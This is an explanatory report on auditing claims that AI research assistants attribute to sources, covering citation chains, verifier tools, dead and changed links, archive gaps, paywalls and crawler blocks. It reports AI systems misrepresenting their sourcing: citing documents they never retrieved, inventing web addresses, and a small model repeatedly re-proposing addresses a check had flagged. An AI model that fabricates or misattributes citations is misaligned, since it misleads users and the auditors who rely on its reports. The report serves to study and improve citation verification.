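# Barriers to reaching the original source when auditing claims that AI attributes to it

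## What it takes to trace an AI's claim to its original source

AI research assistants use language models to search the web, gather documents and write reports that cite sources for most factual statements. An AI-attributed claim is a statement that such an assistant presents as coming from a named source. Checking one properly requires finding and reading the original source, the document in which a person or institution first set out the claim with its evidence. Librarians, fact-checkers and law clerks did this work long before language models existed, and much of the difficulty has little to do with AI. Books go out of print, publishers charge for access, and agencies lose track of their old reports.

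The auditor is the person or system that draws the conclusion from the check. The auditor can delegate much of the work to a verifier, a program that fetches cited sources and judges whether they support the claim. Most verifiers also run on language models and make their own mistakes.

### One claim and the documents behind it

In an invented example, an AI report on rural drinking water contains the sentence "About 31 percent of farm wells exceed the nitrate limit" and cites a 2021 review article. The auditor finds the figure in the review, which cites a 2004 book. The book gives the same figure in a chapter on fertiliser, with a footnote to a 1987 report by a state environmental agency. The figure comes from measurements by the agency's staff, who sampled 412 shallow wells in two counties after the spring rains and found 128 over the limit.

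The 1987 report is the original source. The review and the book are intermediary sources, later documents that repeat the claim and point back towards the original. The citation chain is the whole series of documents, each citing the one before.

Everyone along this chain copied the number correctly, but the AI's sentence is still wrong, or at least much too broad. The original figure covers shallow wells in two counties during a wet spring, and the AI applies it to "farm wells". An auditor who stops at the review will find a perfect match, because the qualifications were lost before the figure reached the review.

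Academic style guides have long had rules for tracing a claim to its original source. Los Angeles Harbor College Library's *Citations*, a guide to American Psychological Association style, tells students to find, read and directly cite the primary source where they can. They may use a secondary source when, for instance, the original is out of print, unavailable or in a language they do not understand. These reasons cover many of the barriers an auditor meets. Students who cite a secondary source write "as cited in" to show readers which document they read.

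AI systems can cite a source they never retrieved without disclosing that they took the claim from somewhere else. *The Interface Is Downstream* (Ouilhet Olmos, 2026) describes a personal AI agent that credited a claim about courage to a note on a book by the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio. The agent had never retrieved the note, which contained nothing about courage. It had taken the claim from one of its own earlier summaries, which credited the note. The paper calls such a citation "relayed" and a citation to a document that the system did retrieve "direct". A reviewer classed 20 of the agent's 33 citations as relayed, and the excerpt from the credited source fully supported the claim in only two of those 20. The counts come from one man's private archive and a single reviewer, so they don't show how common the fault is elsewhere.

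An auditor cannot assume that an AI read the document it cites. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) logged two commercial models as they wrote reports with web search. GPT Luna 5.6 opened 95 of the 496 documents it cited, or 19 percent, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458, or about 2 percent. Luna worked almost entirely from search-result snippets with a median length of 585 characters. Because a snippet comes from the page itself, an unopened page does not prove that the AI got the claim secondhand.

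In the wells example, an AI could therefore read only the 2021 review but cite the 1987 agency report, which looks more authoritative. The verifier would then start with the document that is hardest to obtain, with no sign that the AI had taken the claim from an easier one.

### The verifier's steps, and where each can fail

A verifier extracts the claim and its reference, finds the document, fetches it, reads the text and compares it with the claim. If the document is not the origin of the claim, the verifier follows its reference back and begins again. *Ref Verifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) presents a tool for peer reviewers that does all of this except follow references back, and reports separate measurements for most of the steps.

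Extracting citations from an AI's text is easier than determining how much of the text each citation covers. The pattern-matcher in *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) found all 578 citing sentences in a benchmark, with 12 false alarms. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the paper's program also assigns it to every uncited sentence before it in that passage. This is a sensible guess about how language models write, but where it is wrong, the verifier will search the cited source for a claim that the AI never attributed to it.

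To find the document, Mocan and colleagues' tool looks up the reference in three scholarly indexes, Semantic Scholar, Crossref and OpenAlex. Its success depends on their coverage, the share of real documents of a given kind that an index contains. Coverage is likely to be poor for documents like the 1987 agency report, which belongs to the grey literature (reports, theses, working papers and official documents issued outside commercial publishing). A dead web address or a fabricated reference (one to a document that never existed) also stops the search, and all three problems can produce the same empty result.

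A source can be hard to fetch because it is behind a paywall or login, on a site that blocks automated readers, or in a book that has never been scanned. Of 992 references in academic papers, Mocan and colleagues obtained the full text of 57.6 percent. The share was 86 percent in computer science and physics and 35 percent in biomedicine. Of the 421 references they couldn't obtain, 231 had no free copy anywhere on the web and 77 lacked an identifier such as a DOI. The other 113, roughly a quarter of the failures, had a free copy that their tool missed.

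Even when the verifier obtains a file, it may not be able to read the whole source. The 2004 book may exist only as a poor scan, which optical character recognition (OCR), the conversion of page images into searchable text, turns into gibberish. The agency might have published in a language that the verifier handles badly. The file may also contain only part of the document. Reviewers who tried the tool reported that for some paywalled papers it retrieved only the publicly visible first pages and then returned "Not Supported", with no warning that the rest was missing. This is worse than a refusal because the result looks like a finding. An access failure is any outcome in which the verifier does not obtain the readable text of the cited source, so these results were access failures despite being labeled "Not Supported".

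Comparing a claim with its source can go wrong even when the verifier has the complete text. When the tool had to find the passage relevant to a claim, it succeeded for 98 percent of claims tested against abstracts and 68 percent of those tested against whole papers. The text of a web page can also change while its address stays the same, which is called content drift, so the verifier may be comparing the claim with words the AI never saw.

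Few systems take the last step of following a reference back to its source. *SurveyGen-I* (2025), a program that writes literature surveys, is an exception. A language model picks out the citation markers worth tracing in a retrieved passage, and the program then looks for the paper that introduced the idea, because a secondary account may be distorted. But it adds only that paper's abstract. In the wells example, an abstract could easily give the 31 percent and leave out the spring rains. This step fails altogether when the book has no footnote, or when its footnote leads to another book that has none.

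Access probably gets worse with each step back toward the original source. Onweller and colleagues found that more than 94 percent of the links in reports by leading commercial models worked, and for GPT-5.4 only one link in 2,159 failed. Those links are only the first step, and they lead mostly to web pages that a search engine had just returned. The academic references that Mocan and colleagues tested are closer to what an auditor meets at the second or third step. The tool could reach 90 percent of references from 2020–2022 but only 45 percent of those from before 2015. If those rates held independently for a chain of one recent paper and one old one, a verifier could read both about 40 percent of the time.

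### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Checking a claim that an AI attributes to a source involves asking whether the document exists, whether the verifier can open it, whether it supports the claim, and whether the claim is true. Answering one of these questions settles less about the others than people tend to assume.

The agency report may exist only in a single filing cabinet, where no program can open it. It may open immediately but contain no figure for wells. It may also support a claim that is false because the laboratory used a faulty test in 1987. An AI can also attribute a true statement to a document that does not contain it. Verifiers check whether the source that an author names supports the assertion, whatever the rest of the field believes, which is how Mocan and colleagues define the task.

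*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes failures of existence, where there is no such source, from failures of faithfulness, where the source is real but does not contain what the AI attributes to it. Even in the reports whose links nearly always worked, Onweller and colleagues found factual support for only 39 to 77 percent of the attributed claims, depending on the model. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing evidence, lists five conditions that current systems often conflate: a citation is present, the source is relevant, it supports the claim, it contradicts the claim, and the writer has left evidence out.

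A source that doesn't mention a claim is different from one that contradicts it. *LLMpedia* (2026), which writes out a language model's encyclopedic knowledge and then checks it, requires its automated judge to rule a claim "insufficient", never "refuted", when the evidence doesn't mention it. Without this rule, a naive judge confuses the two and counts too many claims as false. The rule concerns whether a claim is true. When the question is whether a source made the claim, its absence can count against the attribution, provided the verifier has read the whole source. If the AI credits the 2021 review with a figure that the complete review doesn't contain, the attribution fails, even though the figure may be right. A verifier who has read only the first two pages can't draw that conclusion from the figure's absence there.

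### The verdicts

An audit of an AI-attributed claim can end in one of five verdicts.

| Verdict | What the auditor knows |
|---|---|
| Supported | The text states the claim, or the claim follows directly from it. |
| Not supported | The text that the verifier read contradicts the claim or contains nothing that bears it out. |
| Exists but unread | A catalogue entry or other independent record shows that the document is real, but the verifier has not obtained its text. |
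| Not found | Searches have turned up neither the document nor a reliable record of it. |
| Chain ends in no source | The references lead back to a document that asserts the claim with no evidence and no further reference. |

An auditor needs further evidence before counting "not supported", "exists but unread" or "not found" against the AI. For "not supported", the auditor has to confirm that the verifier had the right document, in the right version and in full. The auditor must also say which link in the citation chain failed. If the 1987 report contained no figure near 31 percent, for example, the error would be in the 2004 book, and the AI would have accurately reported the review it cited.

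The label "exists but unread" describes only the auditor's access to a source and is not evidence for or against the claim. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) used an automated judge to check 6,852 citations, and it labeled 188 of them (2.74 percent) "unverifiable." For 45 of the 188, the judge's notes mentioned a refusal by the publisher's site, a cookie wall or a page that would not load. He treats 45 as a minimum because the judge may not have noted every access problem. He also warns that the label combines citations that nobody could decide with citations that the judge merely could not reach.

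A failed search can be weak evidence that a source doesn't exist. In *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a benchmark for detecting invented legal citations, an agent built on GPT-5 looked for an unpublished court opinion from 2006. It found no entry in CourtListener, a free archive of case law, or in Google Scholar, but a web search turned up a filing in a federal district court that quoted the citation. The agent correctly concluded that absence from both services did not prove the citation was invented. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) similarly tells people who ask its archivists for documents named by an AI that the citation may be incomplete, the document may be in another institution, or the AI may have made it up.

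"Exists but unread" and "not found" are both forms of "unresolved", the verdict that the evidence obtained neither confirms nor refutes the attribution. Each also records the reason, which is easily lost. For example, *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) instructs its automated judge to give a "page not found" message the same label as weak support.

"Chain ends in no source" is mainly a finding about the literature. Someone published a figure without evidence, others repeated it, and the AI repeated it after them.

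### Minutes against days

An auditor that works while the AI is still writing has to judge each sentence before it reaches a reader. Mocan and colleagues' tool took a median of 634 seconds per manuscript, and the median manuscript had 39 references, so it spent very roughly 16 seconds on each reference. Retrieval typically took more than 65 percent of that time. Waiting longer would often not help, because such an auditor can search only the open web and the databases its operator pays for, and it has no one to ask for a source it can't get there.

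A librarian can walk to the stacks, use the university's subscriptions, write to the agency, ask a colleague who reads the language or request an interlibrary loan. According to HKUST Library's *Document Supply Statistics*, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology filled 81.47 percent of its 2,411 requests to borrow from other libraries in 2024–25, in 3.06 days on average. The University of Pennsylvania's libraries quote two to five business days for an article and seven to fourteen or more for a book. People usually turn to these services after quicker routes have failed, which suggests that much of what a verifier reports as out of reach could be obtained given more than a few minutes.

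Librarians also run out of time. In *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*, Vergano reports the Library of Virginia's estimate that ChatGPT now generates 15 percent of the reference questions it receives by email, some of them with invented citations. Sarah Falls, who runs researcher engagement there, says it is "much harder to prove" that a unique record does not exist, and that the library will probably have to tell users that it limits the time it spends on checking. Still, a librarian who wrote to the state agency might have the 1987 well survey within a fortnight, while a verifier running alongside the AI, even if it worked correctly, would probably have returned "not found" in under a minute.

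## Dead links, changed pages and invented web addresses

Most of the citations in an AI's report are web addresses, so a verifier usually starts by requesting a page. A failed request alone often doesn't show whether the site removed the page, the server is down or the AI invented the address.

### What a server sends back

Suppose the state agency in the wells example once posted its 1987 report online, and the AI cites that address. The verifier sends a request, and the server replies with a three-digit status code. Code 200 means the request succeeded. Code 404 means the server found nothing at that address. Code 410 means the owner has permanently removed the page, but many sites send 404 for removed pages too. An auditor who gets a 404 can't tell whether the agency deleted the report in 2015 or never posted it.

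A timeout, when no reply arrives within the time the verifier allows, is even less informative, because the server may have closed years ago or may be busy for a minute. Other codes mean that the server has refused the request, for instance because the verifier has sent too many. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026), a benchmark that tests AI agents on unsolved biomedical questions, at first counted such temporary refusals as missing records, which overstated the number of invented references more than tenfold.

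Code 200 can mislead too. After redesigning its site, the agency might redirect every old address to its home page. The verifier would then receive code 200 and a page that doesn't mention nitrate. Other servers send a "page not found" message with code 200, which engineers call a soft 404.

*When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (Zhang, 2026) measured how often this happens by requesting random, nonexistent addresses on about 1,500 sites in October 2026. Of the sites that answered, 13.1 percent returned 200. A language model classified 28 of the 172 misleading replies as ordinary content, since a home page reads like a normal page whatever address led to it. To catch misleading replies, a verifier has to compare the reply with what the address should hold, or with what the site sends for an address that certainly doesn't exist.

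Zhang also downloaded 7,293 pages with a simple program that doesn't run the scripts on a page. About 60 percent returned the success code 200, but roughly a fifth of those lacked the page's main content. Many held only menus and an empty frame that a browser would fill by running the scripts, and others held bot checks or error messages. The language model that labeled the pages probably flagged too many. On one part of the data, a review by a second model lowered the estimate from 25.5 to 20.0 percent. A full browser recovers much of the missing text, but it took a median of 19.7 seconds per page, compared with 1.6 for the simple program. Zhang also used simple tests to flag any reply that had fewer than 930 characters, redirected to the home page or resembled the site's reply to a random address. Together these tests caught 79 percent of the unusable pages and wrongly flagged about 6 percent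 of the usable ones.

### Counting invented addresses

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tried to separate dead pages from invented addresses by looking up each failed address in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of saved web pages. For DRBench, a set of 100 research tasks in Chinese and English, they took addresses from existing reports by ten models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper gives a total of 53,090 addresses, but its counts for the ten models add up to only 23,269. The larger number may include models that the analysis left out. For ExpertQA, a set of 2,177 questions from specialists in 32 fields, three models produced 168,021 addresses.

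Their program treated an address as non-resolving if it returned an error code, timed out or failed to connect. The one exception was code 403, which often comes from a site that blocks robots. The program classed a non-resolving address as stale if the Wayback Machine held a copy of the page from any date, and as hallucinated if it held none.

In DRBench, 5 to 18 percent of the web addresses a model gave didn't resolve, depending on the model, and 3 to 13 percent counted as hallucinated. In ExpertQA, 8.2 percent didn't resolve, with rates from 5.4 percent in business to 11.4 percent in theology. Deep research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports, had a hallucination rate of 10.7 percent, against 4.8 percent for models that answer a single query with search. The agents' average is a poor guide to agents in general, because almost three quarters of the addresses came from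 Google's agent, which had a rate of 13.3 percent. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5 percent, lower than that of six of the eight single-query models.

The proportion of stale to hallucinated addresses hints at how a model finds its sources. About 65 percent of the failed addresses from OpenAI's deep research agent were stale, so the agent had probably found those pages through an out-of-date search index. Together, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and the search versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini gave roughly 110 addresses that failed, and none counted as stale because the Wayback Machine had no copy of any of them. Rao and colleagues suspect that these four models write addresses without taking them from search results. That is the most likely explanation, since an archive would normally hold at least some of 110 real pages. However, the result would look the same if the program that extracted the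 addresses had garbled real ones, for example by adding a stray character at the end.

These models are also several generations old, and almost none of GPT-5.4's links failed in the more recent test by Onweller and colleagues.

### Letting the AI check its own links

Rao and colleagues released a simpler version of their check as urlhealth, a free program of 83 lines that a model can run on its own citations. It has four possible outputs.

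| Output | Condition |
|---|---|
| LIVE | The server returns 200. |
| DEAD | The server returns 404, and the Wayback Machine has a copy. |
| LIKELY_HALLUCINATED | The server returns 404, and the Wayback Machine has no copy. |
| UNKNOWN | The server returns any other code, or the connection fails. |

Under these rules, a soft 404 counts as LIVE and a 410 counts as UNKNOWN, even though the 410 code is meant for pages that used to exist.

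When three models could use urlhealth while answering 435 of the ExpertQA questions, the share of addresses that didn't resolve fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the check but kept proposing addresses that the check had flagged. After up to 14 rounds of correction, 48 hallucinated addresses remained.

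A corrected address may not be where the AI got its claim. A model might replace an invented address with a link to a live page on the same subject that it found afterwards. The new link would pass the check, and the auditor would no longer see that the first address was invented.

The low failure rates also exclude the UNKNOWN addresses, which made up 10 to 20 percent of the total. Rao and colleagues opened 600 such addresses, taken from answers that the models wrote without urlhealth, in an automated browser. Of these, 32 percent showed real content, 57 percent led to a paywall, bot check or similar barrier, and 11 percent were dead. Rao and colleagues combine the first two groups and report that 89 percent were live or blocked. A barrier shows that the site is running, but a site can block an automated browser before checking whether the page exists, so some of the blocked addresses could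 still be invented.

### Does a missing copy mean an invented page?

Rao and colleagues call their hallucination rates lower bounds. But they concede that their method counts a real page as hallucinated if the page is no longer online and the Wayback Machine never saved it. This error raises the rates, while other errors in the method lower them.

| Error | Class assigned | Effect on the hallucinated share |
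|---|---|---|
| A real page has gone, and the archive never saved it | Hallucinated | Too high |
| A live page times out or returns a temporary error, and the archive never saved it | Hallucinated | Too high |
| An invented address leads to a soft 404 | Live | Too low |
| An invented address is on a site that refuses robots with code 403 | Left out of the failures | Too low |
| The archive saved an error page at an invented address | Stale | Too low |

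One passage in the paper gets the first error backwards, claiming that gaps in the archive cause invented addresses to count as stale. The paper also cites the browser audit as support for the lower bound. But if most of the UNKNOWN addresses were live, leaving them out of the failures was correct. Only dead or invented addresses among them would make the rate too low.

Web archives lack copies of many real pages. In *Scholarly Context Adrift*, Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2016) looked up 1,059,742 web references from scientific articles published between 1997 and 2012. For 151,888 of them, about one in seven, none of 19 web archives held a copy. Scientists had cited these pages in print, so apart from misprints nearly all of them must have existed. The Wayback Machine was one of the 19, so a search of it alone would have missed at least as many.

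If the Wayback Machine misses one in seven dead pages, some addresses counted as hallucinated would in fact be real pages that it never saved. Stale pages made up 6.6 percent of the addresses from OpenAI's deep research agent, so another 1.1 percent would be real pages missing from the archive. Correcting for them would cut the agent's hallucination rate by nearly a third, from 3.5 to 2.4 percent. For Google's deep research agent, the same correction would remove only 0.9 points from 13.3 percent. The rates for the four models with no stale addresses would not change.

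Soft 404s have the opposite effect. Zhang's test on random addresses suggests that 13 percent of invented addresses might return code 200, and the method would miss those. Correcting for both errors gives a rate of about 2.8 percent for OpenAI's agent and about 14.3 percent for Google's. These rough figures ignore the other errors in the table, but they suggest that the published rate was too high for OpenAI's agent and too low for Google's, so "lower bound" is the wrong description. The method most disadvantages systems that find real but short-lived pages, because it counts some of those pages as invented.

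### Publishers that block the archive

The one-in-seven figure predates recent moves by news publishers to block the archive. In late 2025, The New York Times imposed what the Wayback Machine's director called a "hard block", according to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine*. The newspaper's stated reason, quoted in Engadget's *Publishers are blocking the Internet Archive*, is that the archive lets AI companies use Times articles without permission.

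Counts of publishers restricting the Internet Archive vary with the sites included. WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026) reported that 23 major news sites were blocking the archive's crawler, the program that collects pages. Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* cites a count of 241 news sites with restrictions, made by the journalism site Nieman Lab. A later headline, *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive*, gives a higher number for local outlets alone.

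The Guardian, by contrast, lets the archive's crawler in but keeps its articles out of the service through which programs search the archive, according to WIRED. Rao and colleagues rely on such a service for their automated check. If the Guardian deleted an article that an AI had cited, urlhealth could return LIKELY_HALLUCINATED even though the archive had saved the page.

Reddit began blocking the archive in 2025, and some models cite Reddit heavily. It accounted for 15,273, or 18.2 percent, of the web addresses that GPT-5.1 gave in ExpertQA. If a user deletes a discussion that began after the block, the auditor may find neither the page nor a copy. Publishers imposed these blocks to keep their work from AI companies, but the blocks also make it harder to check claims that AI attributes to those publishers.

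The original text can also be lost even if the page still opens. The digital rights group EFF (2026) points out that archived copies are often the only reliable record of how a news story first appeared, because newspapers edit stories after publication and don't always say so.

### How many pages vanish or change

Link rot is the disappearance of pages that links once led to. *When Online Content Disappears* (Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues, 2024), a Pew Research Center study, found that 38 percent of a sample of web pages from 2013 were no longer accessible ten years later. The study counted a page as lost only if it returned an error, so it counted soft 404s, which load without an error code although the original content is gone, as still accessible.

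Older links fail more often. *Research Artifacts in Software Engineering Publications* (2024) tested links to the data and programs that accompany research papers and found 4.8 percent dead for papers from 2022 and 29.8 percent for papers from 2017. An auditor who follows a citation chain back meets older links at each step, and may reach a dead one early if the chain passes through Wikipedia. According to a summary of the Pew study in ISSN's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024), 54 percent of Wikipedia's pages have at least one dead reference link.

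Pages cited by AI disappear at a similar rate. In October 2026, Zhang requested 4,795 pages that AI systems had cited in ExpertQA answers from 2023. Judged by status codes alone, 11.8 percent were dead. The figure rose to 16.0 percent when he also counted error messages, substitute pages and abandoned sites that returned the success code, 200.

Some widely quoted figures combine dead links with links that lead to something else. Jones and colleagues report that in 2014, Zittrain, Albert and Lessig checked the web references in the *Harvard Law Review* and found that only 26.8 percent still led to the material originally cited. In their main text, Rao and colleagues cite this work for the claim that over 70 percent of the journal's links "no longer resolve". But a link can resolve and still lead to a different text. Although Rao and colleagues state the finding correctly in their appendix,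 an auditor who read only the main text would get a wrong figure for link rot.

Content drift is harder to measure than link rot because it requires knowing what the page used to contain. Jones and colleagues looked for the archived copies made closest before and after each citing article was published. If the two copies had nearly the same text, they assumed that the page had looked like that when the article cited it. They could establish this for only about 30 percent of the references. When they compared those copies with the live pages, more than 75 percent of the pages had changed. The home page of the IceCube Neutrino Observatory had changed completely in about three months in 2009, while a table on a University of Hawaii astronomy page was identical after 19 years.

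Most changed pages still support the claim. Zhang used the passages that ExpertQA's creators saved in 2023 to test whether each page still supported the same claim. Among readable pages whose saved passage had supported the claim, only 5.8 percent no longer supported it. The two studies differ in their pages and time spans, but much of the gap between their results probably comes from what they measured. A new menu or list of announcements changes a page's text without changing the sentence that an AI cited.

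The 5.8 percent figure excludes pages that the program couldn't properly read. When Zhang treated every reply with code 200 as the cited page, 21.9 percent appeared to have lost their support. Of the 274 pages behind that higher figure, 217 were bot checks, error messages, empty frames or other unusable replies, so nearly four fifths of the apparent drift was access failure. A language model judged support in both counts, so some of the difference may be due to its errors.

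### Working links to the wrong document

A page can also fail to match a claim because the AI linked to the wrong document. Jeong tested three models that could search ten biomedical databases. Of the 4,863 citations they produced, about 35, or 0.7 percent, pointed to documents that didn't exist. But a language model that checked the title and abstract of each real document classified 15.9 percent as not supporting the claim. A second model classified 10.6 percent this way, and people without medical training flagged an even smaller share in a small check. The true rate will remain uncertain until specialists review the cases.

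In one of Jeong's examples, an AI stated that a COVID-19 vaccine was about 91 percent effective and cited a record number in PubMed, an index of medical papers. The number leads to a study of eye disease that never mentions a vaccine. The efficacy figure was roughly right, and the AI had named the correct trial. "Not supported" is the right verdict on the citation, but an auditor who also wants to know whether the claim is true should look for the trial that the AI named.

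PubMed numbers are permanent, so content drift can't explain this mismatch. But the content at an ordinary web address can change. If the agency's page has nothing about wells today, the AI may have cited the wrong page, or the agency may have rewritten the right one.

### Saving the text when the AI reads it

The surest way to tell a wrong citation from a changed page is to save the text when the AI reads it, along with the address and the time. Zhang could measure lost support only because ExpertQA had kept its passages from 2023. The saved text should be exactly what the model received. When GPT Luna 5.6 works from a search-result snippet, as it mostly did in the logs of Singha Roy and colleagues, a copy of the full page would not show what the AI read.

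Some monitoring systems store a checksum, a short code computed from a page's text. If any character in the text changes, so does the code. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) used checksums to test whether daily changes in AI search engines' citations came from changes in the cited pages. A checksum takes up almost no space and doesn't copy the publisher's work, but it shows only that something on the page changed, which could be a figure the AI cited or the date at the top. For an audit, it works best alongside the saved text. If the company that runs the AI keeps that text, a checksum stored with someone else when the text was saved lets an auditor confirm that nobody has edited it since.

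If nobody saved the text, the auditor has to look for a public copy from about the right date. The Memento protocol gives programs a standard way to list the copies of a web address that public archives hold, with the date of each. An auditor can therefore search many archives at once and pick the copy closest to the day the AI wrote its report. Klein and Van de Sompel, in *Content referenced in scholarly articles is drifting*, recommend "robust links", which carry the date of the citation and lead to an archived copy as well as the live page. An AI could write its citations this way automatically, but it would still have to check that the archive had captured the page itself and not a bot check or an empty frame.

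### What an auditor can conclude

If a link is dead but an archive has a copy, the AI almost certainly didn't invent the address. The auditor should open the copy to make sure it isn't a saved error page, then compare it with the claim. Suppose the agency's report has gone from its site, but an archive saved it a week before the AI wrote its answer. If the copy contains the 31 percent figure, the verdict is "supported", and the auditor records the copy's date. If the copy is complete and lacks the figure, "not supported" is reasonable, because the page is unlikely to have gained and lost the figure within days. If a copy from six years earlier lacks the figure, that is much weaker evidence, and the claim remains unresolved. If the archive lists a copy that won't open, the verdict is "exists but unread".

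A dead link with no archived copy gets the verdict "not found". This is a reason for suspicion, and a stronger one if the link points to a prominent page on a site that archives save regularly than if it points to a Reddit discussion or an article in a newspaper that blocks archives. An AI can invent an address for a real report, just as it can attach the wrong PubMed number to a real trial, so the auditor should search for the report by title before suspecting a fabricated reference. When dozens of a model's links fail and none has an archived copy, the auditor has good evidence that the model makes up addresses, but any one of those links may still have been real.

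If a page opens but no longer contains the claim, its current text doesn't show what the AI read. A saved text or archived copy from the right time can show that the AI reported the page correctly and the site changed it later, or that the claim was never there. Without one, the attribution stays unresolved. A page that does contain the claim needs the same check, because the agency could have added the 31 percent figure after the AI cited the page.

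## Paywalls, logins and sites that refuse automated readers

A verifier may be unable to get the text of a web page even when the page is online, unchanged and at the right address. The site may charge for the text, require free registration, or block programs while showing the page to anyone with a browser. A verifier often can't tell which barrier is in place, because each can produce the same error code, or a page with the right title but no article.

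The auditor needs to know which barrier stopped the verifier, because the remedies differ. Suppose the publisher of the 2021 review in the wells example charges 40 dollars for it. A librarian at a university that subscribes could open it in a minute. The 1987 agency report might be in a free archive that requires an account, which anyone can create with an email address. A newspaper story about the wells might be free to read on a site that blocks programs, in which case the auditor only has to click the link. If the verifier writes "could not access" for all three, someone has to work out again what went wrong.

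### Refusal codes

Four status codes give some information about the barrier.

| Code | Standard meaning | Likely reason when a verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|
| 401 | The request lacks valid login details | The text requires an account, free or paid |
| 402 | Payment required | The site charges programs for the page |
| 403 | The server refuses the request | A paywall, a block on programs or a block on the visitor's country |
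| 429 | Too many requests | The verifier has asked too often in a short time |

Code 429 is the only one of these that usually goes away with waiting, so a verifier should try again later before recording a failure. Code 403 is the least informative because servers use it for almost any refusal. Code 402 was rarely used until companies began to sell paid crawling, in which a program's operator pays for each page the program fetches. A page that returns a 402 to a program may therefore be free to a person using a browser.

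In July 2026 the web-data vendor HasData tested how 592 sites whose published rules ban GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for training data, respond to it. *The AI Crawler Block Index* (2026) reports that 22.2 percent returned HTTP status code 401, 403 or 451 (the code for legal restrictions) and 10.9 percent returned 402 (payment required). Another 5 percent sent a challenge, 2.4 percent limited the rate of requests, and 2.3 percent showed a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to separate people from programs. Many sites served the page despite their ban. HasData gives that share as 39.5 percent in the text and 47.1 percent in a chart.

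### A login page that passes for the article

Many sites send no refusal code. When someone without an account requests an article, the server may redirect the request to its login page. The final code is then 200, as it is when an old address redirects to a home page, so a verifier that checks only the code will record that it opened the source.

A paywalled article is harder to detect than a login form. Publishers usually show non-subscribers a page with the title, authors, abstract and reference list, and sometimes the opening paragraphs. This page also returns HTTP status 200 and may contain several thousand characters of genuine text, so Zhang's cut-off of 930 characters wouldn't flag it.

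More elaborate checks can fail too. *DeepSciVerify* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that compares a scientific claim with the cited paper's abstract and turns to the full text if the abstract isn't enough. The program accepts a download as full text if it has at least 1,500 characters and doesn't start like a correction notice, so a long abstract with a reference list could pass. The tool by Mocan and colleagues also compares the title on the first page with the reference, but a preview can pass this check because it includes the paper's real first page. This is probably why some paywalled papers were judged "Not Supported" based on their opening pages.

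A better check compares the download with the catalogue record. If the record gives pages 112 to 131 and the file has two pages, the verifier doesn't have the article. A password field, a final URL containing "login", or an article that stops before its methods section is also a warning sign. A simple program can check for all of these.

### Published rules and actual blocks

Most large sites publish a file, robots.txt, that lists which programs may visit which parts of the site. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) traces the convention to 1994 and stresses that compliance is voluntary. Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites, also notes that the formal standard, RFC 9309, doesn't treat the file as access control. A verifier that respects a ban in robots.txt never requests the page, so it receives no status code. Its log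 should record that it skipped the page because of robots.txt, or the auditor may take the missing page for a dead one.

Some sites also enforce a ban by refusing requests from programs with certain user agents, the names that programs give with each request. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tested almost 2,900 reputable news sites by requesting each home page under a neutral name, then under the names of two crawlers associated with Anthropic, changing nothing else. ClaudeBot was refused by 24.8 percent of the sites and Anthropic-AI by 18.0 percent. Of the sites that refused both, fewer than half had also banned both in robots.txt, so the file is a poor guide to what a server will do. These figures leave out sites that also refused the neutral program, so they understate how often sites refuse automated programs.

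By May 2025, 60 percent of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file used it to ban at least one AI crawler from the whole site, up from 23 percent in September 2023. Among sites that an independent rating service classes as sources of misinformation, the share was 9.1 percent. A verifier that obeys robots.txt could therefore be barred from a newspaper's story but allowed to read a distorted copy of it. This difference disappears for some enforced blocks, since misinformation sites refused ClaudeBot about as often as reputable ones did.

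Many of these bans target programs that collect training data, which isn't what a verifier does. ChatGPT-User, the name ChatGPT uses when it opens a page at a user's request, is closer to a verifier. In May 2025, 45 percent of the reputable news sites banned it, and 53 percent banned GPTBot. Bans are much rarer on the web as a whole. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) examined the top million websites in August and September 2025 and found that 6.5 percent banned ChatGPT-User and 10.6 percent banned GPTBot. Among the thousand most visited sites, however, 25.2 percent banned GPTBot.

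*State of Web Access 2026* (2026), by Zyte, which sells scraping tools, reports much higher figures. In its sample of 11,100 landing pages, 12.7 percent of the sites ban AI crawlers by name and another 27.2 percent ban all programs. These figures are hard to reconcile with the million-site study, in which only 4.0 percent of sites banned even Google's search crawler. The two studies may have sampled different kinds of sites or counted partial bans differently.

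Publishers have an economic reason to refuse AI crawlers. AI companies send far fewer readers to the pages they copy than search engines do. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) quotes Cloudflare data from mid-2025, when Google's crawler fetched about 14 pages for every reader Google sent to a site, while OpenAI's fetched 1,700 and Anthropic's 73,000. It also reports that, between July 2025 and January 2026, nearly seven times as many sites blocked AI crawlers as blocked traditional search crawlers.

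### When the AI can read a page and the verifier can't

Newer settings distinguish between kinds of AI traffic and can block verifiers. Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026) announced new defaults for sites that join its service from 15 September 2026. On pages with advertisements, the defaults block training crawlers and agents but admit search crawlers. Cloudflare (2026) defines agents as programs that act "in real time on a person's behalf", which describes a verifier fetching a cited page. Site owners can change the settings.

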